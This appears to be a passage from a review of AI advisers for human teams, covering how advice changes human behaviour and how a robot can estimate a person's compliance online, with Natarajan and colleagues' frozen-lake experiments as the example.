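Adding an adviser changes the environment. Anschel and Keren explicitly state an assumption that much of this research shares, that the person being watched behaves as if nobody were watching. They call this a "keyhole" setting. An adviser is useful only if it changes what people do, so the assumption can't hold for long.

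TIC and Socratic learned their models from teams that had no adviser, and the compliance probability corrects for this only at the step when a message is sent. From the next step on, the filter uses the intent dynamics learned from those unadvised teams. It therefore treats a firefighter who was told to go to bridge 1 just like one who chose it, with the same probability of giving up on it later.

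People may come to rely on the adviser. Suppose that, in the recordings, an officer who finds nobody at bridge 1 has a 10% chance of giving up on it at each step, and so a 65% chance of giving up within ten steps. An officer who trusts the adviser to report any problem might have only a 2% chance per step, or 18% within ten steps. TIC would still predict that the officer will sort out the misunderstanding alone, so it would underestimate the harm of saying nothing and might stay silent when the officer most needs a message.

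The "Keep up the good work" on Socratic's screen means only that the estimated benefit of advice is too small to justify a message, but a player waiting at a box could reasonably think it means the robot is coming.

Some people may ignore the adviser. TIC calculates the benefit of a message as if everyone will follow it, so it would keep interrupting these people without producing the expected benefit.

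People may also learn from the advice. If the adviser always recommends bridge 1 first, a regular team will start going there without being told. This is good for the team, but the adviser's model still uses the old odds of the team going to each bridge, so the adviser may send messages that nobody needs.

Reliance and learning could look the same while the adviser is running, because both can raise the team's score. To tell them apart, researchers could remove the adviser after several weeks and compare the team with one that never had it. The advised team would do better if it had learned, and might do worse if it had come to rely on the adviser. Players in the Socratic trial had only three games of each kind with advice, which is probably too few for either effect to show.

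Designers could record teams with the adviser running and retrain the model on those recordings, with the latest message included in the description of the situation. The new model would then send different messages, people would adjust to those, and the designers would have to repeat the process. The messages and people's responses may stop changing much after a few rounds, but nobody has tested this with TIC or Socratic.

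### Estimating compliance during the task

An adviser can also learn how a particular person responds while the task is under way. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, built a robot that does this. It represents its uncertainty about a person's compliance with beta distributions, which are easy to update after each response. With a single beta distribution, the estimate is

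compliance = (*a* + times followed) / (*a* + *b* + number of messages)

where *a* and *b* act like imaginary earlier responses. To start from Socratic's figure of 0.9, a designer could set *a* to 9 and *b* to 1. If the person ignores the first three messages, the estimate falls to 9/13, or 69%, and a fourth refusal takes it to 64%.

This could change an adviser's decisions. In the earlier example of two rescuers heading for different bridges, the message would save three people if everybody followed it, and the cost *c* and the threshold δ were both 1. If the gain counts only when the firefighter complies, the adviser should send the message only when 3 × compliance − 1 is more than 1, which requires compliance above 67%. It would therefore stop sending the message after the fourth refusal.

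An adviser that stops sending messages can't detect when the person becomes willing to listen again. The planner that Natarajan and colleagues built also updates its estimate within the futures it simulates, so it can, in principle, account for what it would learn by intervening. Simple counting is also slow to reflect a change. With the same starting values, somebody who followed 20 messages and then ignored five would still have an estimate of 83%. Giving recent responses more weight would help, but make the estimate less stable.

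Natarajan and colleagues tested their robot in two experiments. Each participant steered it across a frozen lake, laid out as an 8 × 8 grid with holes and slippery squares. Participants could identify slippery squares 90% of the time in clear conditions and 40% in fog, while the robot could do so 75% of the time in both. After the person chose a move, the robot could allow it, block it or make a different one. The person could then accept the robot's decision or insist on their own move.

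The first experiment had 30 participants, one of whom the researchers excluded. The robot followed a fixed rule about when to intervene, and each person tried five versions: no help, blocking a move with or without an explanation, and taking control with or without an explanation. Teams scored highest when the robot took control and lowest when it gave no help. Explanations didn't significantly improve scores, but people liked them. Most people ranked blocking with an explanation first, and most ranked taking control without an explanation last.

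The second experiment had 28 new participants, and the analysis covers 25 of them. It compared the adaptive robot, which estimates compliance, with the fixed-rule robot and a version designed to make the team fail. Teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than the others. Of the 25 participants, 17 preferred the adaptive robot and five preferred the fixed-rule one.

These results don't show how much the compliance estimate contributed, because the adaptive robot also searched many moves ahead, while the fixed rule looked only a short way ahead. Natarajan and colleagues did compare their robot with a similar planner that had no model of the person. Their robot did better, including with players whose compliance changed during the game, but those players were simulated.

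The scores also don't carry over to an adviser, because this robot could overrule people and an adviser can't. In the first experiment, taking control worked best. The method of estimating compliance does carry over, but it is harder for an adviser to use. On the lake, the robot blocks a specific move and immediately sees whether the person insists on it. An adviser that recommends bridge 1 has to watch several moves, and if the firefighter goes there, it can't tell whether the message was the reason.

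A low compliance estimate can also have more than one cause. In clear conditions, people on the lake saw better than the robot, so they were often right to insist. An adviser with only one compliance figure per person can't distinguish somebody who never listens from somebody who refuses bad advice. It would send both of them fewer messages, when it should send the second person better ones. Separate estimates for different situations, such as fog and clear weather, would help, but each would need its own evidence. People in these experiments played only two rounds with each version of the robot, so they didn't measure how compliance changes over weeks with the same system.
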